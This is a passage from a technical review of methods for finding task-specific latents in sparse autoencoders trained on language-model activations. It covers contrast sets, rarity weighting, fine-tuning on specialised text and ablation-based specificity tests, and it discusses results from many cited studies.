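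Two variations that Smith and colleagues tried bear directly on the learning claim. In one, they reset some latents at random before fine-tuning, in case all the latents already represented common features. In the other, they added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training text, which made the relevant features more common. Neither made a significant difference to detection. Smith and colleagues warn that their measurements may be too noisy to reveal a small effect, but a large one should have been visible.

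On the new kinds of prompt, linear probes trained on the SAEs' copies of the activations performed worse than probes trained on the originals. The probability that a probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one was 0.048 lower with the Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 lower with an SAE fine-tuned on chat data. Fine-tuning therefore recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance.

The refusal result looks much better for SAEs, perhaps because refusal is simpler than harmful intent. Kissane and colleagues started from a direction already known to affect the model's behaviour. Harmful intent, as Smith and colleagues labelled it, includes requests that the model goes along with after a jailbreak. It might combine many features, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. Alternatively, the model may have suitable features that the SAE learns badly. Smith and colleagues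 consider both explanations, but their results don't show which is right.

### Retrieving text for a rare subject

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from OpenWebText. They then fine-tuned a general 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on the retrieved text. The SAE had originally been trained on OpenWebText too, so retrieval mainly increased the share of physics in its training text.

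Searching for training passages by similarity of meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when the test text was physics instructions rather than papers. Favouring passages for which a training update would also reduce the loss on the original physics sample gave a small additional gain. Repeated training on the physics sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the instructions. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE was learning the sample's layout, which is also a risk with medical exam questions.

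Muhamed and colleagues also measured how well SAEs covered rare words. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens it most strongly promotes as the model's next output. They then checked what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list, from the most common to the rarest. The SAE trained on retrieved text covered significantly more of the rare tokens than one fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText. Coverage is better evidence of rare features than reconstruction is, but a latent can promote a rare word without representing the concept behind it.

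Their best-known result comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both jobs. Accuracy for the group it classified worst was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on retrieved biographies. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 12.5 percentage points as a "12.5% increase." After they also retrained the classifier, the difference fell to half a point (89.0% versus 89.5%).

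Gender is not a rare concept, so this gain doesn't show that the fine-tuned SAEs recovered rare features. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the gain to more relevant latents, since 908 were active in the fine-tuned SAEs and 602 in the general ones. They also used labelled examples of all four groups to choose which latents to remove, so the results are close to a best case for both types of SAE.

A second version of the experiment tests the learning claim more directly. The researchers cut each general dictionary to an eighth of its size, which presumably removed some latents that the task needed. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and fine-tuning the smaller dictionaries on retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. With a retrained classifier, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 57.1% to 88.5%. Specialised text seems to help most when the dictionary is too small to cover the subject without it.

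### Giving more weight to large errors

Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE trained on retrieved text still favours whatever is common in that text. They therefore tried a different objective, called tilted empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the N examples in a batch. The tilted version replaces the average with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

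where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and for very large t it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it gives the weight of each example in a training update:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Suppose 99 tokens each have a loss of 0.1, and one token, with a feature that the SAE has not learned, has a loss of 2. Ordinary training gives that token 1% of the weight. It gets about 6% when t is 1 and about 99% when t is 5.

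The formula gives more weight to large errors, though, and a rare feature doesn't always cause one. If a feature is both rare and weak, missing it adds little to the loss on any token, so tilting does little to recover it. A common token can also have a large loss if its activation is unusually large, as the first token's often is.

Muhamed and colleagues first tried the method on a very small model trained on children's stories. It reduced the largest errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. But the SAE had only 64 latents, and about 16 were active at a time. The average latent was therefore active on about a quarter of all tokens, far more often than in ordinary SAEs.

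The physics SAEs are a more realistic test. With tilting, a larger share of the tokens that an SAE's latents promoted were rare, and the share grew with t. But tilting also made latents active on a wider range of text. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as better coverage of rare concepts in exchange for less precise control over them. Their explanations of these broader latents predicted activations better than their explanations of the ordinary specialised SAE's latents, which were no easier to explain than the general SAE's. Tilting may therefore help an SAE detect that something rare is present without giving each rare feature its own latent. The Bias in Bios result came from SAEs trained without tilting.

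### Controlling which latents are active

Other objectives change how often latents are active or which ones can be active together. Smith and colleagues, for example, penalized frequent latents, but the rest of the frequency distribution kept much the same shape, so the number of rare latents did not noticeably increase. They measured reconstruction and interpretability but did not test whether the SAE had gained any particular rare feature.

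Group Bias Adaptation, a method from 2025, sets activation frequencies more directly. It divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts each latent's offset during training until the latent activates at about its target frequency. A simpler version provably recovers every feature if the data follow a certain statistical model. In a real language model, reserving latents for low frequencies makes some available for rare features, but a latent can also meet its target by activating on an arbitrary mixture of rare tokens.

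Temporal SAEs add a loss term that encourages some latents to keep similar values on neighbouring tokens. This favours lasting properties, such as the topic of a passage, over single words. It might therefore help avoid latents that only track lexical cues, since a latent for "wait" is active only briefly. The main reported gain is smoother, more coherent latents with similar reconstruction quality. These results do not measure how many rare features the SAE found.

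A distribution-aware method from August 2025 modifies BatchTopK by scoring each latent over a whole batch, then selecting activations only from a pool of the highest-scoring latents. This is meant to stop rare but strong activations from displacing weaker ones that carry more information, which is almost the opposite of recovering rare features. With a small pool, a latent needed for only one or two tokens in the batch could easily be excluded. Reconstruction and performance on other tasks can show which pool size works best overall, but neither measures how many rare features the smaller pools exclude.

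### What becomes common in a narrower domain

Training on narrower text can help a small dictionary cover a subject. Suppose that 1% of general text is medical and that a disease is mentioned only in medical text. Training on medical text alone makes the disease 100 times as common. If Templeton and colleagues' threshold held for small dictionaries, 16,000 live latents would be enough to cover a disease mentioned about once in 16,000 medical tokens. The same disease would be mentioned about once in 1.6 million tokens of general text, so a general SAE would need about 1.6 million live latents.

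But every other purely medical feature also becomes 100 times as common. If "patient" occurs a thousand times as often as the disease in general medical writing, it still does after the change. Features that occur in all kinds of text, such as negation, remain about as common as before. The new dictionary can therefore give more latents to medicine as a whole, but the rarest medical features are still the last to get one. As this would lead us to expect, O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAE has latents for negation and conjunction.

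Small training sets make rare features even harder to recover. O'Neill and colleagues trained each SAE on 49 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that most latents had not settled after about that many tokens. A disease mentioned once in every five million tokens of medical text would appear only about ten times in O'Neill and colleagues' training set, which may be too few for a latent to form even if the dictionary has room.

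The refusal experiment also found a generic latent. The third-ranked latent in the SAE trained on conversations represents the end of a harmless instruction, and it probably activates on most instructions in ordinary conversations, since most are harmless. It helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but it would be as uninformative as a latent for punctuation in a search for latents specific to, say, requests about weapons.

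## Whether matching or reweighting for background frequency changes what is found

Kissane and colleagues changed the dictionary but kept the contrast set and the score the same. Testing the selection claim requires keeping the dictionary fixed and changing only the comparison texts or the weight each latent gets, to see whether different latents rank highest. If task-specific latents then move up the list, they were already in the dictionary, but the original ranking had placed them too low to be noticed.

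No published study appears to have compared matched and unmatched texts for the same task in a language model and checked whether matching makes the top latents more specific to that task. The evidence is mostly indirect. Some studies match their texts carefully but don't report what they would have found with unmatched texts. Others change the weighting but measure how well the latents work for search, not how specific they are.

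The closest attempt is in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), which looked for safety-related latents in Gemma-2-2B using about 86,000 prompts. It first ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on benign ones, which put broadly active latents at the top. One was active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones, with nearly the same strength on both. The paper then switched to a filter that includes Cohen's d. Ranking by strength alone would not have been a safe replacement, because six of the 13 latents already validated were active more often on refused prompts but slightly more strongly on benign ones. Cohen's d itself corrects only partly for background frequency, as the earlier worked example showed.

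### Building a matched contrast set

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) explains the reason for matching. If two sets of text have similar syntax and meaning apart from the target property, latents unrelated to that property will be active about equally often on both. The difference in frequency will then be roughly zero for these latents, however common they are.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example wants to find latents for carrying a digit. She first chooses the one thing that should differ, whether the units add up to ten or more. She then writes minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in this and as little else as possible. For example, "27 + 35 =" needs a carry and "23 + 75 =" doesn't, but both have the same four digits, topic, format and length. She should also count tokens, because a model may split two equally long texts differently. She then compares activations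 at the same position in both texts, here the equals sign, so that latents that track position cancel out.

*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) applies the same idea to slang. It compares a term's slang and literal uses, and counts a latent as active only if it is active on the term itself. A latent that only detects the word is active in both uses, so the comparison excludes it. A search for backtracking latents could likewise compare uses of "wait" that signal backtracking with uses that don't.

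Even perfect matching makes unrelated latents cancel only on average. If a latent is active on a share q of the texts in both sets, and each set has n independent texts, the measured difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 200 texts in each set, the standard error of the difference in frequency is 4.9 percentage points for a latent active on 40% of texts and 0.3 points for one active on 0.1%. Among a hundred latents that are unrelated to the task and active on 40% of texts, about four would differ by ten points or more by chance. A ranking by frequency difference therefore still favours common latents somewhat, even when the texts match perfectly. Minimal pairs reduce this problem, because a latent that responds to the shared words will usually be active on both texts in a pair or neither.

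### Minimal pairs on a large scale

*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) uses 46,579 sentence pairs to find latents for 104 linguistic patterns, such as tense and the passive voice. The two sentences in each pair have the same meaning but differ in one pattern. For 14 of the patterns, a language model wrote the pairs and a separate program confirmed that the meanings matched. The pairs cover finance, biology, sports, fiction and news, so that a latent for one subject isn't mistaken for a latent for grammar.

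Harel-Canada and Sahai searched for each pattern separately. Had they pooled all the pairs, a latent that responded only to the passive voice would have shown about 1/104 of its true difference. Their selection score for latent j is

$$s_j = |\Delta\mu_j| \times \text{purity}_j \times \text{consistency}_j$$

The first factor is the average difference in activation between the two sentences. Purity, measured on ordinary web text, is the share of cases in which the latent is more active on the version with the pattern. Consistency is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across the five subjects.

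The consistency factor can change a ranking greatly. Suppose one latent has differences of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the five subjects, while another has 2.5 in finance and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.5, but the first has a consistency of 7.9 and the second 0.5, so the first scores about 16 times as high if their purity is equal.

Only 2–4% of the candidates passed the combined filter. The filter is strict, but the pass rate could also be low because it rejects good latents. The filter also can't catch every lexical cue. English passives nearly always contain a form of "be", and often "by", whatever the subject, so a latent for the word "by" could do well on all three factors. Catching it would require testing active sentences with the same words, such as "She was standing by the door".

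A strict filter on single latents can also miss a pattern that several latents share. In Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, Harel-Canada and Sahai found the same pattern spread over 5 to 15 latents that each distinguished the sentences only weakly, so they combined latents into one direction.

### Cut-offs on background frequency

A simpler approach is to leave the texts unchanged and discard latents that are too common in general text. *ContextBench* (2025) discarded Gemma Scope latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. For a set of SAEs on Llama, it used an upper limit of 0.061% and a lower limit of 0.012%. A latent active on 0.1% of tokens would be kept in Gemma Scope but discarded in the Llama SAEs, so there is no standard cutoff.

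An upper limit on background frequency can also remove specific latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searched for language-specific latents among those active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language. Suppose a latent is active on every Danish token and nothing else. If a tenth of the background text is Danish, the latent's background frequency is 10% and a 2% limit removes it. If the background text is all English, its frequency is close to zero and the same limit keeps it.

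Lower limits on frequency can discard many of the rarer features that larger dictionaries are partly meant to capture. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) evaluated a latent only if at least 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens activated it, and at least 90% of those texts still activated it when shortened. Together these rules excluded 51% of the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of about a million.

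*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) starts with looser limits, meant only to remove obvious latents for grammar and syntax. It keeps a latent if it is meaningfully active in the target text, more characteristic of that text than of others, or concentrated in particular chapters. It then examines the evidence for each remaining latent to determine whether the concept belongs to the subject or is just part of the background.

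### Weighting latents by rarity

With a 2% limit, a latent active on 1.9% of tokens counts in full and one active on 2.1% doesn't count at all. Rarity weighting is more gradual. The usual weight comes from text search, where it stops words like "the" from dominating comparisons between documents. It is called inverse document frequency, or IDF:

$$\text{idf}_i = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

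Here N is the number of items in a reference collection, and nᵢ is the number of those items on which latent i is active. A latent that is active on every item gets a weight of zero.

The generic latent in the earlier example was active on 40% of task tokens and 30% of background tokens, and the specific one on 2% and 0.02%. If the researcher counts over 10,000 background tokens and multiplies each difference in frequency by the IDF (with natural logarithms), the order reverses:

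| Latent | Difference in frequency | Active background tokens | IDF | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10 points | 3,000 | 1.20 | 12.0 |
| Specific | 1.98 points | 2 | 8.11 | 16.1 |

The specific latent is 1,500 times rarer in the background, but its IDF weight is less than seven times as large. This makes IDF less erratic than a frequency ratio. If the specific latent were active on four background tokens instead of two, its ratio would halve, but its IDF would only fall to 7.60 and it would still rank first. However, IDF also favours latents for cue words such as "wait", as the ratio does.

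*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) applied IDF weighting to the latents of an SAE trained on a search model that turns each passage into a single vector. The most common latents tended to be abstract and hard to interpret. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the top latent after weighting was described as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and had a weighted activation of 5.80, compared with 1.62 for the next latent.

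People who saw only the descriptions of a passage's latents and their weighted activations picked the right passage from ten candidates 94.3% of the time, which shows that the weighted lists are informative. Park and colleagues didn't report how well people did with unweighted lists, so we can't tell from this result how much the weighting helped.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Terms* that the frequencies of SAE latents in search models roughly follow a Zipf curve, as word frequencies do, so a method designed for words might suit latents. This let them put the latents directly into BM25, a standard search formula that includes an IDF weight. Their version of IDF gives a negative weight to anything found in more than half of the documents, so a dense latent shared by a query and a document would count against the match. This is again evidence about search, and the IDF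 weight is only one part of the formula.

### The same dictionary with and without weighting

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, isolated the effect of weighting more cleanly by comparing results with and without IDF on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma-2-9B. The task was to match entries across systems, such as the same mathematical statement written for two proof-checking programs. For each entry, they averaged each latent's value over the entry's tokens, then ranked the candidates in the other system by cosine similarity.

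They also tried the model's raw activations, and a random dictionary with the same sparsity, weighting and number of latents. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. An entry scores 1 if its true counterpart ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

| Task | Raw activations | SAE, unweighted | SAE with IDF | Random dictionary with IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle (proof checkers) | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 | 0.865 |
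| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 | 0.349 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 | 0.146 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 | 0.533 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 | 0.788 |

Without IDF weighting, the SAE did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and beat them by at most 0.012 in the other three. With weighting, it beat them on every task. The random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the raw activations on every task. Good results therefore required both the learned latents and the weighting. On some tasks, including Metamath and the Chinese terms, the random dictionary with weighting beat the SAE without it, so leaving the common latents at full weight can hurt performance more than using random directions.

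Yang and colleagues then examined 2,315 correct matches to see which latents made the entries similar. Latents active on more than 1% of tokens in the Pile accounted for 56–91% of the similarity without weighting, depending on the task, and 0–6% with it. One latent, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of Pile tokens. It was among the five largest contributors in 99% of the matches without weighting, and in none with it.

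The formula guarantees some of this change because it is designed to shrink common latents. The right answers also moved up the ranking, which is more useful evidence. For example, the English counterpart of the Chinese term for "fee" is "fee for conference." Without weighting, the notation latent supplied 53% of the two terms' similarity, and the right answer ranked 40th. With weighting, a latent for fees and payments supplied 88%, and the right answer ranked first. The fee latent was already in the dictionary, as the selection claim predicts.

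The results for larger dictionaries also fit that claim. As the dictionary grew from about 16,000 latents to a million, the weighted score on the HOL Light task rose from 0.817 to 0.935, while unweighted scores drifted down. The larger dictionaries apparently contained more useful latents, but the common latents obscured them unless down-weighted.

Removing only the first principal component from the raw activations is a much cruder correction, but it sometimes does as well. It raised the score on Chinese terms from 0.650 to 0.760, slightly above the SAE with IDF, so Delisle and Tan's dominant direction may be much of the problem on that task. On Metamath, however, it lowered the score from 0.210 to 0.151. The SAE's advantage was also smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where it beat the raw activations on 13 of 14 measures.

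The top latent after weighting wasn't always sensible either. In one error, "has name" ranked above the correct "has first name" because both shared a top latent labelled "variable names in programming code". Notation latents also still contributed a lot to the matches between mathematical statements.

A bigger obstacle to applying this result to task-specific latents is that Yang and colleagues measured matching, and a latent can help tell two theorems apart without helping the model prove either. They also counted frequencies among the entries they were matching, so a latent active on every entry got no weight. That makes sense for telling entries apart, but a researcher looking for arithmetic latents might want one that is active on every sum, so she would have to count frequencies in general text instead.

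### A matching test on brain signals

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much of a contrast remains after matching, using SAEs trained on models that process EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often name a latent after a concept if removing the concept from the input changes the latent's activation. The study compared the effect of removing the alpha rhythm, at 8–12 Hz, with that of removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. It measured how much each latent's activation frequency changed and averaged over all latents.

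Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha had on average 7.33 times the effect of removing the other band. But alpha is a much stronger part of the signal, so removing it also altered the recordings 3 to 8 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit to each recording until both edits distorted it equally. The average ratio of the effects then fell to 1.42, and the ratio stayed above one in 19 of the 27 combinations.

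Most of the apparent preference for alpha therefore disappeared once the edits were the same size. The remaining ratio averaged 1.81 for one of the two EEG models and 1.02 for an image model that received the recordings as pictures. A ratio of 1.42 is weak evidence that the latents respond to alpha in particular, because the test recordings came from only 2, 4 and 15 people in the three datasets and alpha was compared with only one other band.

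Cao and colleagues also tried correcting for size afterwards, which is closer to reweighting. Dividing each effect by the change in the signal gave a ratio of 1.32, but dividing by the energy removed gave 0.28, which would mean that the latents respond less to alpha than to the other band. A researcher who matches in advance still has to decide what to equalise, but she can measure the response to edits of equal size, whereas correcting later requires assuming how the response would scale.

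Cao and colleagues say that the size of this effect in language models is untested. They suggest that edits to text might differ in the number of tokens they change or in how far they move the model's activations. One control for Ma and colleagues' word insertions would be to insert the same number of unrelated words.

### When matching removes too much

Some differences between texts are part of the task, so no choice of texts can remove them. In the carrying example, 27 + 35 = 62, the digits of the two numbers being added total 17, but the digits of the answer total 8. Without a carry, as in 23 + 75 = 98, both totals are 17. A carry always lowers the answer's digit total by 9, so every such pair of sums has this difference. A latent that responds to the digits of the expected answer could therefore be mistaken for a carrying latent, however carefully the researcher matches the sums.

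The opposite mistake is to match on something that the task itself produces. People and models use words like "therefore" and "wait" more often when they reason. A researcher could control for "wait" by keeping only backtracking passages that never use it, but such passages may be unusual, and the latents she finds may not apply to ordinary backtracking.

It is safer to add ordinary passages that contain "wait", though this can also hide relevant latents. A model might write "wait" and then use that word as a signal to check its work. A latent for the word would then be part of how the model backtracks, but it would be equally active on both sets and score zero. A latent that drops out of a matched comparison doesn't distinguish the behaviour from the word, but the model may still use it.

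Careful matching also tends to produce small sets, which give imprecise frequency estimates for rare latents. SLAM's 46,579 pairs, for example, come to about 450 per pattern. A latent with a background frequency of 0.02% is active ten times in 50,000 tokens on average. If activations are independent, a frequency estimate based on 10 activations has a standard error of about 32% of the estimate, and one based on 100 has an error of about 10%.

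*A Universal Vibe?* requires a latent to activate at least 10 times in total and on at least 5% of slang tokens before evaluating it as a slang detector. It doesn't apply this rule before choosing its top 100 latents, because that would change which latents made the list. So a top 100 can depend on when the researcher applies a filter, as well as on the texts and the score.

### Multiplying by frequency instead

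Some researchers deliberately favour frequent latents. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. To find latents for concepts such as objects and motions, the researchers multiplied Cohen's d by the share of samples on which the latent was among the 64 active ones. This is roughly the reverse of rarity weighting. In the earlier example, the generic and specific latents had almost the same Cohen's d, 0.21 and 0.20. The generic latent is active on 35% of all tokens in the two sets combined, and the specific one on about 1%, so a score of this kind would be about 36 times higher for the generic latent.

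Grant and colleagues wanted latents they could intervene on. In a TopK SAE, a latent can have a high average activation and still not be among the 64 active latents on many samples. Its value on those samples is already zero, so switching it off or multiplying it changes nothing. A latent that is rarely active is therefore of little use for reliably altering a robot's behaviour, however specific it is.

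*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a language model adopts, also sets a minimum frequency, keeping only latents that are active often enough to be characteristic of the target text. Requiring activity on nearly every sample would be too strict, because an SAE often splits one feature among several latents. Assuming an average split among 2.5 latents, the study sets the minimum at 1/2.5, or 40% of samples. A latent could meet this minimum in the target text and still be rare in general text, so a researcher could combine the minimum with rarity weighting.

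Grant and colleagues' score does not penalize latents that are active on everything, although Cohen's d removes those whose activity doesn't differ between tasks. When they switched off the selected latents, they found that some represented general movements with no clear connection to the concept.

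## Whether selected latents matter to one task or to many

Grant and colleagues had to switch latents off to find out which ones governed general movements, because selection scores measure when a latent is active, not how it affects the model's output. A latent active only on sums might write to a direction that later layers ignore, while one active on many kinds of text might carry a signal that matters for little besides sums.

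*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect a linear probe implies for a latent with an estimate of how switching the latent off changes the model's output. Where the two agreed on the direction of the effect, the probe overstated its size by a median factor of 7.5 to 11. The probe also gave little or no weight to some latents that mattered, almost always because it used only the last token and those latents were never active there.

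### The specificity gap

A more direct test is to switch off the latents chosen for one task and measure how much worse the model gets at that task and at others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, summarise the result as a specificity gap. Let Δ with subscript A and superscript B be the accuracy that the model loses on task A when the units chosen for task B are off. With n tasks, the gap for task A is

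$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose switching off the latents chosen for arithmetic lowers the model's score on sums by 60 points. If switching off the latents chosen for spelling, translation and capital cities lowers that score by 50, 55 and 45 points, the average gap is only 10 points, and the "arithmetic" latents are mostly ones that would have been chosen for any task. If the other three sets lower it by 5, 0 and 10 points, the average gap is 55 points.

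The formula compares different sets of latents on the same task, because some tasks are more easily disrupted than others. Comparing one set's effects across several tasks would mix up how specific the latents are with how easily each task is disrupted, although both methods give the same figure when averaged over all the tasks.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, has a similar measure called Targeted Probe Perturbation. It trains a probe to recognise each class of text in a dataset, switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, and compares the drop in that probe's accuracy with the drop in the others'. This measures whether a probe can still detect a concept in the activations, rather than whether the model can still do a task. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the score also depends on how the probes were trained, including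 the batch size.

### Components, neurons and latents

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. The last three are multiple choice. In indirect object identification, the model has to end a sentence with the right person's name, as in Makelov and colleagues' sentences about Anna and Paul.

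For each prompt, they made an altered version with a different answer, for example by swapping the two names in a sentence or reordering the choices in a multiple-choice question. Each unit's score was the change in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the probability of the right answer. A unit with the same activation on both versions therefore scored zero.

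They did this for 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% of units on each prompt. The units that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit, the set of units that the task is supposed to rely on. They then set every unit in the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

The units could be whole components of the model, single neurons or SAE latents. Components are either attention heads or MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Across five models, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons. Li and Subramani tested SAE latents only on Gemma-2-2B, with the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer:

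| Unit | Average circuit size | Share of one prompt's top units that are in the circuit | Mean gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | about 23 | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The component circuits could not have been much more task-specific than they were, because they consist almost entirely of Gemma-2-2B's 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits contain mostly the same blocks. The latents are as task-specific as the neurons with about a tenth as many units, which is evidence against SAEs offering only generic latents.

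The average hides large differences between tasks, however. Two of the six tasks, logical expressions and indirect object identification, showed no gap for any kind of unit, so the other four must average about 42%. The result for logical expressions means little, because the model was right only 51% of the time on a two-way choice, which is barely above chance, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

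A large gap also doesn't show that the latents do what the task's name suggests. In all three multiple-choice tasks, the two versions of a prompt differ only in the order of the choices. A latent for a scientific fact would probably have similar values on both versions and score low, while one that helps pick the answer's letter would score high. The circuit for science questions may therefore include few latents for scientific facts.

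### Indirect object identification

Indirect object identification provides the clearest example of a selection rule that finds generic latents. Li and Subramani switched off all 256 latents in the circuit, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead switched off each sentence's own top 10% of latents, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the latents shared across sentences encode the template, while those that select the name vary by sentence.

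The rule that a latent must matter on half of the prompts makes this outcome likely. Suppose the prompts use 100 names equally often, two per prompt. A latent for "Frodo" can be important in only about 2% of them, however decisive it is there, so it cannot reach 50%. Latents that don't depend on the names can reach it easily. The rule therefore favours common latents, even though it counts how often a latent is important rather than how often it is active.

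Three things weaken the contrast between the two ablations. The top 10% on a single prompt is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 latents, many more than 256. The researchers also picked those latents for their effect on that prompt, so ablating them was certain to do some damage. Finally, accuracy can stay at 100% while the right name becomes much less probable, as long as it remains the model's most probable output.

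The 256 latents may also not encode the template. The template is identical in both versions of a sentence, and a latent with identical activations would have scored zero, so these latents must respond at least slightly to the swap. They might, for instance, indicate that a name stands in a certain place, regardless of whose name it is. That would still make them generic and still explain why the model can name the right person without them.

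### Addition

Addition gave the opposite result under the same rule. Its circuit included 41% of the top latents on an average sum, compared with 22% for indirect object identification. The model lost all of its accuracy on sums when this circuit was switched off, and about 26–31% when another task's circuit was switched off. Much of that smaller loss may simply reflect how easily addition is disrupted. Li and Subramani's figures imply that removing an equal number of other latents, drawn at random from those that scored on sums, also reduced accuracy by at least a quarter.

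Selecting only latents that matter on many prompts works for addition because sums have much in common. A given digit appears in about a third of two-digit sums, and every sum uses the same operation. The rule works for selecting latents involved in a computation that recurs across prompts, but not latents for names that change from prompt to prompt.

But the altered version of a sum was another sum, so every digit could change at once. The circuit could therefore include latents that detect numbers as well as latents that add them. Few prompts in the other five tasks depend on two-digit numbers, so a latent for digits would look specific to addition. Adding subtraction or counting to the comparison would show how much of the gap is due to addition itself. The choice of comparison tasks matters here, as the choice of comparison texts does in a contrast set.

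### Latents active on nearly every prompt

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected latents by frequency alone. They studied tasks that the model has to pick up from its prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence;
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words;
- applying rules about made-up categories;
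- translating single words.

Each task had 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families, and the prompts in a family shared a template or a set of examples. A latent qualified if it was active on the last token of at least 90% of all prompts and, in at least 90% of families, on the last token of at least 90% of the family's prompts.

The rule doesn't compare activity on the task with activity on other text, so a latent that is active on everything would pass. Even so, only 4 to 78 latents qualified per task, out of about 65,000 in each of three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

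Some latents qualified for more than one task. Hoang and colleagues measure the overlap between two tasks as the number of latents that qualified for both divided by the number that qualified for either. The highest value was 0.40, between copying and labelling in the TopK SAE, where four of the five copying latents were also among the nine labelling latents. In the ReLU SAE the highest value was only 0.13, between labelling and the rule task, but this measure is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. About 12 of the 25 labelling latents were also among the 78 latents for the rule task.

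None of these latents were among the thousands that the researchers had selected for a fifth task, changing which country the model associates with a city. For that task, the researchers looked for latents that changed the answer to Japan when their values were copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. Copying a latent's value has no effect if the value is the same on both prompts. The lack of overlap between common and specific latents may therefore be partly due to how the two searches were designed.

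The latents that qualified were important. Hoang and colleagues switched off each set on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and compared the effect with that of switching off 20 random sets of the same size, matched for activation frequency and strength. Switching off the nine labelling latents in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% for the random sets. The selected set reduced accuracy more than the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the smallest drop was only 4.3 points.

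The random sets were matched for frequency, so the damage isn't just what any common latents would cause. The match can't have been perfect, because every latent that passed the selection rule was selected, and the random sets had to be drawn from those that failed. But a small difference in frequency is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

Each set of latents was tested only on its own task, so nobody can compute a specificity gap from these results. Switching off the TopK SAE's labelling latents would also switch off four of its five copying latents, and would probably damage copying. Only three of the 239 selected latents pushed the model's output in a consistent direction across prompts. One might expect this variation if the latents help copy or look up whatever word the prompt contains.

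### Task latents buried among dense ones

Earlier work found that task-specific latents can be present but hard to see. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot → cold, big → small", the model follows the pattern and gives opposites for new words. Averaging its activations at the arrow over many such prompts gives a "task vector". Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt with no examples makes the model give opposites too.

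*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) examines which latents make up a task vector. Passing the vector through an SAE gave mostly irrelevant latents. In early experiments on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, the relevant ones were mixed in with dense latents and latents for repeated patterns. The task vector is also an average over many prompts, unlike any activation the SAE was trained on, which may have made the problem worse.

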